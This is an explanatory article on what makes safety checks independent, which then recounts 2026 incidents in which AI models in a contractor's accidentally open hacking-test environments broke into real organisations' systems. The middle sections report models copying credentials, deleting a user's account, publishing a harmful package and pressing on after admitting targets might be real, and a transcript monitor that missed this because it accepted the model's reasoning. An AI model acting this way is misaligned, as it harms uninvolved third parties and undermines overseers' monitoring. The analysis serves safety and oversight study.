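# Independence of safety checks between developers, contractors and evaluators

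## What makes one safety check independent of another

A safety check examines a piece of work to find errors before the work can hurt anyone. Industries whose work can be dangerous rarely rely on a single check. A nurse calculates a dose and a colleague calculates it again. A company trains an AI model and then lets an outside group look for dangerous behaviour in it. A second check adds protection for little effort when the two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. It adds little protection when the second person works from the first person's notes or assumes that the first person has already looked.

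A safety check is independent of an earlier one, as used here, if it is no more likely to miss an error because the earlier check missed it. Organisational separation matters only indirectly, since firms with different owners can still miss the same errors, and colleagues at neighbouring desks can check a point independently if they use different methods.

AI safety checks usually involve three parties. The developer trains the model. Contractors are firms the developer hires to build or run part of the work, including the environments where models are tested. Evaluators are outside organisations that test the models or review the developer's safety claims. In 2026 it emerged that one contractor's test environments had been open to the internet while models from four AI companies ran in them, so it matters who had checked what and who had only assumed someone else had.

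### Verification, validation and sign-off

Engineers divide checking into verification and validation. Verification means producing objective evidence that a product conforms to its requirements, and validation means producing evidence that it solves the right problem and suits its intended use. NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the procedure the agency's independent software checkers follow, takes both definitions from standard 1012 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

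The independence of a second team's check depends partly on what the team checks the software against. If the requirements give the wrong maximum speed, a team that verifies the software against them can work hard, find that it conforms perfectly, and still pass the error along. Only a team that goes back to the software's intended use has a chance of catching the mistake.

Sign-off is a formal approval without which work may not proceed, whereas verification is meant to establish facts about the work. Either can happen without the other. Under NASA's procedure, checkers recommend whether a project should go on to the next stage, but a recommendation is weaker than a sign-off. An official can also sign a form without having looked at anything. A ceremonial check is one that is recorded as done but could not, or in practice does not, change the outcome.

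### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The usual account of what makes checkers independent comes from a three-part explanatory annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE standard 1012 (IEEE, 2005). The current edition of the standard is IEEE (2025).

Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools. If a second version of a tool would cost too much, as with a compiler or a large simulation, they may share the developer's, but must first test it for faults that could hide errors in the software.

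Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check. The checkers decide which parts to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the programme's management and the developer at the same time, without needing anyone's permission.

Financial independence means that the developer does not control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a developer whose project is running late can spend the checkers' money on fixing the project's problems.

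An organisation can have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a committee's review of how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that had managerial independence because it reported directly to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme. However, part of its funding for the work came from the programme.

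IEEE grades five common arrangements:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
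| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the system | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, checking mainly that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The grades are judgements, and people dispute them. The National Academies committee was harsher on the modified form, because the checkers take their direction and funding from the organisation that directs the development teams. The word "embedded" can also mislead. In AI, an "embedded evaluator" is somebody from an outside organisation who works inside the developer, which is closer to what IEEE calls "integrated" than to what it calls "embedded".

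Regulations generally require the classical form of independence where an error could kill someone. Other projects may settle for less because distance from the work delays findings, which are of little use after a launch. The US Air Force told the National Academies committee that the further its checkers sat from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them.

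All of this describes the checkers' position, who pays them and whom they answer to, but not how often they miss the same errors as the developer. The annex on reused software in the same standard contains the assumption that if checkers build a separate prototype to compare with the real program, the likelihood of similar errors in both "should be small or unlikely". Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs, is a reason to be careful with that assumption.

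### What a second check is worth in numbers

If two checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1). The political scientist Jonathan Bendor made the point with car brakes, in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If a car has two separate brake circuits that each fail one time in ten, it will be left without brakes one time in a hundred, and a third circuit makes that one in a thousand. Redundancy, which means having more than one means to the same end, is attractive because it can produce an excellent system from mediocre parts.

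Now let the misses go together to some extent. Write *p* for the share of errors that each check misses, and *r* for the correlation between the misses. At *r* = 0 a miss by one check leaves the other's chances unchanged, and at *r* = 1 the two checks miss exactly the same errors. The share that gets past both is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that both checks miss an error if they are independent. The second is the covariance of the two misses, which measures their extra overlap. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, the sum is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, so 3.7% of errors get through, nearly four times the 1% expected if the checks were independent.

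Dividing the formula by *p* gives *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), the chance that the second check misses an error that the first one missed. Here that chance is 37%, so the second check misses more than one in three of the errors it is needed to catch, compared with one in ten errors overall. Using both checks still lets through only 3.7% of errors, whereas one check alone would let through 10%. A correlated check can therefore be worth having, but it helps much less than it appears to, and at *r* = 1 it doesn't help at all.

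*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies that limiting case to ten AI safety techniques used together. If their failures correlate perfectly, all ten protect no better than one would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one way to reach that case by accident. If AI models from one source write, defend and test a piece of software, there will be some flaws that the builder introduces, the defender overlooks and the tester never tries, even though the process formally has three stages. The size of *r* in a given case has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from an organisation chart.

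### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, cites the standard example, the DC-10 airliner. The aircraft had three hydraulic lines, each a backup for the others, but all three ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident destroyed that part.

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a report in NASA's archive, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the common cause. The same rule applies to checks. If each checker misses 10% of errors, and 2% of all errors are invisible to every checker because the document they all work from is wrong, then two checks together miss about 2.7% of errors, three miss about 2.1%, and a hundred still miss 2%. Early in that series, spending money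 on correcting the document would start to do more good than spending it on another check.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) sorts related failures into two types that apply well to checking: those where one failure causes another, and those where something external causes both. A primed check, in which the second person hears the first person's answer before working out their own, belongs to the first type because the error passes from the first person to the second. Two teams that trust the same faulty test equipment belong to the second type. Withholding the first person's answer addresses the priming, but the two teams need different equipment, because otherwise they will be wrong together even if they never speak to each other.

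### Sagan's argument that more can be less

Under the formula above, correlation alone can make a second check worthless but never harmful. Harm requires an additional mechanism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts pressed the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards might leave the sites less secure and described three ways this could happen.

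An added part can introduce a new common cause of failure. Sagan illustrates this with jet engines. Another engine can keep the aircraft flying when the rest have failed, but it can also catch fire and destroy them all. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine fails one time in ten (a number chosen for easy arithmetic) and the aircraft can fly on any one of them, it is lost 10% of the time with one engine, about 8.2% with two and about 11.5% with three, so three engines are worse than one. Sagan reports that Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777. In the nuclear case, the equivalent of the engine fire is a guard who works for the attackers.

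The mechanism that matters most for checking is what Sagan called social shirking. Unlike spare parts in a machine, people know about each other, and they do less when they believe that somebody else will make up for it. When both sides do this, the result is mutual reliance, in which each party checks less because it assumes that the other has checked.

Adding a second checker can let more errors through if both checkers relax. Suppose the careful checker from before, who misses 10% of errors, gains a colleague, and both relax until each misses 35% (an illustrative figure, not a measured one). If their misses are independent, about 12% of errors get past both (0.35 × 0.35), which is more than the careful checker missed alone. The break-even point is a miss rate of about 32% each, the square root of 0.1. If only one relaxes and the other still misses 10%, 3.5% of errors get past both. If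 both relax to 35% and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 19% get through.

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts a case of Sagan's in which two pilots were each supposed to confirm the identity of a pair of helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them. Norman suspects something similar happened before the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. The crash apparently resulted from switches installed upside down, which more than 100 people had reviewed. He may be right, but the crash alone can't confirm it, because a hundred diligent reviewers who all looked at the same wrong drawing would also have missed the error.

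Sagan's remaining mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. He interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, managers at the firm that made the booster stopped supporting a delay after an official reminded them of the backup seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals. Other accounts of that decision emphasize pressure to launch, or rules that had slowly come to treat the risk as normal. Still, the managers do seem to have factored in the backup seal as though cold could affect only the first.

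### The reply that redundancy works where its conditions hold

Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, accepted the warning but challenged the numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) points out that under these assumptions, a force of six guards would be useless. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to about 56% with five.

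Bunn then changed one assumption, so that each added guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by a fixed factor instead of subtracting from it. With a factor of 0.85, protection climbs to about 92% at five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a factor of 0.95, it rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn finds the multiplying version more believable because a great many sites around the world employ far more than six guards, and their operators do not seem to regret it. He adds that more guards can also make each other more effective, since a few guards who expect to lose a fight may well run, while a larger force that expects to win will stand.

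The Air Force told the National Academies committee that its independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, and that the mere presence of a capable team gave developers a reason to do better work. That incentive would be the opposite of developers and checkers relying on each other to catch errors. The Air Force was describing its own programme, though, so its testimony deserves somewhat less weight.

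Other replies concern what counts as redundancy. Yellman held that Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises an objection from George Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards are redundant in the engineer's sense, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job alone. This is a fair but strict test for checks. If five reviewers each read a different chapter, they are dividing the work, and no other reviewer will catch an error that one of them misses. Ghaffarzadegan also simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a guard force. The common cause made security fall as guards were added. Shirking mostly wasted effort and made the common cause worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, though it left the system exposed. The results of such a simulation follow mainly from its assumptions. One assumption here was that the ability to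 supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows, which accounts for much of the result.

Bunn wrote that no public figures existed on how strong the shirking effect is. Sagan later said, at a 2017 event on insider threats recorded in *Insider Threats* (2017) by Stanford's CISAC, that he and Bunn had realised from their exchange how little good empirical work there was. So Sagan established that added checks can do harm, but nobody established how often they do. A more moderate position is that the value of a backup depends on how common shared-cause failures are. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* works this out mathematically for machines. The same seems right for safety checks, except that their value also depends on people doing each check as though nobody else were checking.

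### Four questions for any second check

Outsiders can rarely measure *p* or *r* for a real check, but they can usually find out how the check was done. The four questions below are this reference's own way of comparing checks in very different fields. No standard prescribes them, and a check that passes all four can still miss problems.

1. Did it examine the thing itself? When checkers run a piece of reused software against their own test cases, IEEE counts that as independent analysis. When they read through the developer's test results instead, IEEE lists among the drawbacks that this is "not a totally independent analysis". Whatever the developer failed to test, or failed to write down, is missing from the second check as well.

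2. Did it reach its answer before seeing the first? The National Academies committee wanted checkers to form their view of the problem without influence from the development team "in all instances". A person who already knows the expected answer tends to find it.

3. Can it stop the work? Oddly, none of the three kinds of independence includes this. A team can have its own staff, its own management and its own budget, deliver a damning report on time, and watch the launch go ahead. Either the checkers hold a sign-off, or somebody who does hold one has to act on what they find.

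4. Does it ever find anything? Years without a finding may mean that the developer's work is superb or that the check is ceremonial, and the record looks the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to plant errors and count how many the checkers catch. Nuclear sites do a version of this with their guards, using mock attackers and harmless weapons, and Bunn wanted to use those exercises to settle his argument with Sagan. He added that somebody other than the guards should design them, since a guard force is unlikely to look very hard for evidence of its own shirking.

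## One contractor's open test environment and four AI companies

Irregular is a security company that builds environments for testing how well AI models can break into computer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had models in those environments during 2026. Some of the environments were connected to the internet by mistake, and models from all four companies used the connection to get into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. The earliest known case dates from January, and nobody appears to have noticed the fault until late July.

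The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The tester invents a scenario, hides a piece of secret information (the "flag") on another machine, and has the model break in and retrieve it. Anthropic turns off the safeguards that block hacking in its released models because it wants to know what the model can do, so only the isolation of the test environment protects everyone else. Anthropic told Claude, its model, in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The environment did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

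Neither Anthropic nor Irregular explains what the misunderstanding was or which of them was responsible for isolation. The facts fit three explanations equally well: each company relied on the other to handle isolation, the company responsible made a simple mistake, or nobody had the job.

### How the fault came to light

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then decided to search its own records for similar incidents, and began on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

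The other developers heard from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) dates its notification to 29 July and made the matter public on 4 August. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed its own case that week. Martin asked Irregular whether the three companies were the only ones affected, and a spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that they could not go into details. Google was a fourth. On 18 September, Bloomberg reported that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July, so Google's case stayed out of public view for about seven weeks after that.

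| Developer | Outside systems its models entered | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and another in a case found later | Its own review, 23–24 July; the later case in August | 30 July; 9 September |
| OpenAI | One website | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One company | From Irregular, late July | First week of August |
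| Google | Three companies | From Irregular, late July | 18 September |

The victims in the table can't be summed to get a reliable total, because some of them may be the same. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from August, that models belonging to a few of its customers targeted the same website.

The models copied passwords and other credentials and got into databases that held real users' records, and one Claude model deleted a user's account. Another Claude model published a harmful software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages, though one of them leaked credentials that the model then used.

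When Anthropic published its account in July, it had reached two of the three organisations it described, and neither had detected an intrusion. The only safeguard known to have reacted was the software library's own security system, which removed the package within an hour. That system was independent of the people running the test, and nobody had told the library's operators that this was a simulation.

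### Five checks that could have caught it

The most direct check would have been to try reaching an outside address from inside the environment before testing began. A reply would have shown that the environment was not isolated. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular describes having run this check. Anthropic conceded in July that carefully validating all routes to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several, including a process for verifying that an environment is sealed.

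Testers have to check every route out of the environment. In the environment where a Claude model attacked a real company by mistake, the model's own machine had a direct connection to the outside, so one attempt to connect from it would have shown the fault. In Anthropic's other cases the route was less direct, and a tester would also have had to try from other points in the exercise. That would have been more work, but very little compared with what came later.

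The companies' accounts mention no document that set out whether the environment had internet access or who would confirm it. Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, and OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and sets expectations for isolation. These plans suggest that the earlier arrangements were loose, but not that there were none. A written agreement might have prevented a misunderstanding, but because two companies can sign a document stating that an environment is isolated and both be wrong, it would have been a weaker safeguard than a connection test, which checks the environment itself.

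The only check known to have been made was on the fictional company's name. Irregular says that it typically checks that no real company or website uses an invented name. In this case a real website did, but the site was obscure and the initial review did not make the connection. Irregular adds that the model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the proper target. Anthropic complains that the same instructions set no limits on where else the model could look. Both can be true, and the model had good reason to look elsewhere after failing for hours to get into the proper target.

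Even a perfect name check would have prevented only one of Anthropic's incidents, because the others did not involve a coincidence of names. Closing the connection would have made that coincidence harmless.

In live monitoring, a person or program watches a test as it runs and can end it. Anthropic did this for some high-risk evaluations, but in general it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It names outside evaluations as the main thing its monitoring work had missed. Irregular does not describe any live monitoring of these runs, but it does explain why monitoring them is hard. Hacking is the assigned task, so an ordinary security monitor raises an alarm at nearly everything the model is meant to do.

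Anthropic's later tests support this. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three July incidents, but also that the filters react within the first few thousand words of the transcript, because the instructions describe an attack. A tester who left them on could not have run the test. Monitoring where network traffic goes is much easier than judging behaviour. If an environment is meant to have no internet access, any contact with an outside address, other than the connection to the model itself, is an error, regardless of how harmful it looks. A program can detect that contact without understanding what the model is doing.

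That leaves reading the transcripts, which is how the incidents eventually came out. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs and found 6 affected ones, or about one in 23,500. Suppose that somebody had read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. The chance that the sample contains at least one affected run is

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1000 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. For an even chance, the sample would have to contain about 15,400 transcripts, and for a 95% chance about 55,000. The reader must also recognise the problem on reaching it. In the transcript of the name mix-up that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 2,000 actions and came upon the real company only after about 1,800 of them, so a reader who gave up three-quarters of the way through would have seen nothing wrong.

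Sampling does so badly here because it reveals the opening only when a model uses it, and the models seldom did. A connection test checks for the opening itself, so it works equally well whether models use the opening in one run in ten or one in a million.

### The incident that the first review missed

Infosecurity Magazine dates Anthropic's second account to 9 September. In it, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That brought the number of affected runs to seven. The fault, or a very similar one in the same contractor's environments, was therefore several months older than Anthropic had suggested in July.

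In July, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to look into the incidents. Preparing for the outside review thus led the developer to find its own omission before the review had properly started. The US Air Force made a similar point when it told the National Academies committee that developers do better work when they know a capable checker is coming.

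Anthropic describes the July search as covering the runs in which it believed that Claude could have obtained internet access. But the problem arose because people were wrong about which environments had internet access. A search limited by the company's beliefs will tend to miss cases for the same reason that the company missed them originally.

The second search did not depend on that belief. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, for traces of contact with the internet, such as public addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts may be a concern, since a model may well share blind spots with related models. But the first stage searched for addresses and did not require judgement, and the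 search found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that the method works.

Anthropic knew of all four incidents before it began its large search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that finding them required a search of that size. This doesn't affect the article's more important point, which is about legal duties to report an incident. Those duties begin when a company knows about the incident, and Anthropic did not know about one from January until August, even though few others could search their records on the same scale.

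The January run also exposed a fault in Anthropic's testing software. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was now impossible, and tried to end it with the command provided. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software. The model then looked for other ways to complete the task and got into a stranger's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. An alert for a model that repeatedly tries to stop and can't would have led someone to check the run long before it ended.

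### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the match between what a model does and what its makers intend. Claude had attacked what it believed was part of the exercise, and Anthropic thought this was arguably reasonable because the prompt ruled out internet access. On this view, the environment was the main thing to fix.

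By September Anthropic no longer thought that this was enough. It still held that the incidents would not have occurred in properly isolated environments, but it now also saw two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when that could do harm. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said it believed.

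The evidence is most striking for Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful package. It called the internet a simulation throughout its run. Anthropic showed each piece of output the model had received, by itself, to fresh copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real for only 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model admitted more often that they might be real, but carried on about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when it was told outright that the target was on the public internet.

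Another revision concerns the newest model in the July account, an internal research model. Anthropic had been pleased that it stopped on its own when it realised its target was real. In September, Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. Its original good behaviour now looks like luck, though it might have stopped later in other replays, since a small chance at each step can add up.

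The third case differs because Claude Opus 4.7 knew that the company it attacked, the one with the unlucky name, was real, and assumed it had permission. When Anthropic added evidence of a genuine business to the transcript, the model still acted against the company's site in about two-thirds of replays, the same as without the evidence. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read material. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

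Anthropic was assessing its own product and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, so any single percentage deserves some caution. But the new diagnosis is less favorable to Anthropic than the old one, which mainly blamed a faulty environment built by another company, so if the new one is wrong, self-interest is an unlikely reason.

The assessment also describes an earlier internal check. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests. The difference was within the usual variation and didn't stop Anthropic from choosing that version, which employees found more pleasant to use. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

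### A monitor that accepted the model's explanation

One result in the September assessment bears directly on how to make a second check independent. Anthropic has a monitoring system in which another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads transcripts afterwards and flags alarming behaviour. The system had not been used on these tests, so Anthropic ran it on the old transcripts to see whether it would have flagged them.

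The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The transcript included the model's written reasoning, with a long explanation that everything was a simulation, and the monitor accepted it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the same monitor only the model's actions and their results from the same run, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

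This is an unusually clear example of a primed check. The second reader was nearly useless when it was given the answer in advance, but objected to half of what it saw when it wasn't. Few human cases allow such a clean comparison, because a person who has seen the answer can't be made to forget it and check again.

Seeing a model's reasoning can still help a monitor. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident mainly because the model's reasoning identified the harm. The actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise. It would be sensible to run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate any run that either pass flags. This would cost about twice as much and would have caught both incidents.

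### New rules for contractors, and an outside investigation

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It has since resumed them under conditions it published on 31 August. It has asked every organisation running such tests with reduced safeguards to accept these conditions. Under them, the test environment has no internet access by default, and somebody must verify this before every evaluation. Before the test, the contractor has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision. A live monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond the scope of the exercise.

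The contractor must also confirm that the exercise has a solution. This affects safety as well as quality, because in two of the four incidents the model started wandering after its target had disappeared. In one, the model had broken the target, and in the other, the environment had switched the target machine off after 24 hours, as configured.

My favourite among these rules would be easy to overlook, if a report had favourites.

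Anthropic now wants prompts to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is not real.

Anthropic does not say who verifies the isolation. The conditions are addressed to the organisations that run the tests, so presumably they do. Anthropic has also promised more rigorous assurance of its vendors, but has not said whether it will repeat the connection test itself. If it does not, a contractor's mistaken report that an environment is sealed could still go unchallenged.

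METR's investigation is the other outside check. According to Anthropic, the agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and can be extended. Eight weeks from the September announcement would end in early November. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. Most importantly, METR can examine the transcripts themselves, but Anthropic has already published a long, detailed interpretation of them, so METR will have to make an effort to reach its own view.

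The same question applies to METR's own tests. In a security update of 31 August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed account.

### Irregular's defence and its critics

Irregular makes three points in its defence. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can be unrealistic and may understate the danger. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a customer's tests, and runs thousands of simulations or more in that time. The incidents were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

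Realism is a good reason to give a model internet access on purpose, with everybody aware of it and somebody watching, but it does not explain why an environment was open by accident while the model's instructions described it as closed. The 48-hour turnaround is a fair excuse for not reading thousands of long transcripts, but a poor one for not testing the connection, which would have taken little time. Irregular's figure for how rare the problem was agrees with Anthropic's count, but it measures only how often models used the opening. The trouble also did not always start late, since Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about the 30th of its nearly 1,900 actions.

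The post annoyed some security specialists, whose objections appear in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular had claimed that the developers' disclosures all concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

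Woodward seems right about this. Anthropic described three incidents in three different fictional scenarios, with different victims, and the January case came from yet another exercise. But Irregular's point about the shared cause also matters. Constantin argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would be a story about what models can do, whereas one faulty environment is a story about managing suppliers. This was a common-cause failure, because four competing companies had used the same contractor for testing and one fault could affect them all. Counting causes is more useful for preventing a repetition, though an organisation whose database has been broken into will reasonably count that as a separate incident.

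Woodward also noticed that Irregular gives three explanations for the name mix-up: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and, in its list of lessons, the fact that people keep registering new websites. He thinks only one of these can be the real cause. That is a little strict, since a person can overlook a website because it is obscure. But Irregular does not say whether the website already existed when the contractor chose the name. This matters because one of Irregular's proposed remedies, repeating the name check before each run, helps mainly if the website appeared later.

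His most serious complaint is that an outsider can't verify any of it. Irregular doesn't say how many incidents there were, when it will take its corrective measures, who is responsible for them, or how others could judge whether they have worked. The Record wrongly adds that Irregular did not say whether the affected third parties had been notified. Irregular's post states twice that they were. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests securely but gave no publication date.

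### The UK AI Security Institute's report on its own tests

The critics could point to a recent example of fuller disclosure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident in its own tests in the same month that the Irregular fault came to light. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to find out what an attacker could do with them. Some of the models then acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

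*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures published by AISI. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to the passage of AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, the runs took place from 25 to 28 July, and the attempts failed without causing any harm that AISI knows of.

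AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual amounts of data leaving the research systems. OpenAI reports that AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. AISI took up to three days to notice the problem, whereas it took roughly six months for anybody to find the opening that a model had used in Irregular's environment in January. The security team could detect the problem from the unexpected traffic alone, without reading the models' reasoning or deciding whether their behaviour was part of the exercise.

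The comparison is somewhat unfair to Irregular. About 8% of AISI's runs went astray, so a random sample of 30 of its 122 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including an affected one. Anthropic would have needed to read 55,000 transcripts for the same chance. AISI also knew that its connection was open, which gave it a reason to watch the traffic. A tester who thinks the connection is closed has much less reason to watch, so an accidental opening is more dangerous than a deliberate one.

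AISI's preparation also had faults. OpenAI notes that the instructions identified the networks the models could attack and named some systems they must leave alone, but did not explain how the models could and could not use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) summarises further findings that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. When AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, the model often acknowledged that it might do harm and went ahead anyway. Anthropic replayed the run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The internet access in AISI's tests was intentional, so the false statement in Anthropic's prompts cannot fully explain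 how Mythos 5 behaved in Irregular's environment.

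## Programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

One fault reached four AI companies that used the same contractor. People can also make the same errors when they share nothing except the problem they are working on. The best evidence comes from N-version programming, a technique engineers proposed in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, a majority will fail on only about three inputs in a million.

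Engineers were already using separately written programs as a safety check by the mid-1980s. Two such programs controlled the flaps and slats on the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and they published the results in a journal in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after problems in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200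 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already passed several million tests.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

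To see whether chance could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here *n* is the number of inputs, *K* is the number on which more than one program failed, and *P* is the probability of such a joint failure if the programs are independent. The result is the gap between *K* and the number expected under independence, in standard deviations. It was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 is enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

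The counts for individual pairs of programs are more useful for choosing a second checker. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input. Program 22 was the least reliable in the experiment and failed about ten times as often as program 20, but it got 287 of those 323 inputs right. It would therefore have been a far better check on program 8 than program 20, even though program 20 was right on 99.9% of all inputs.

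One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this from the angle they form at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

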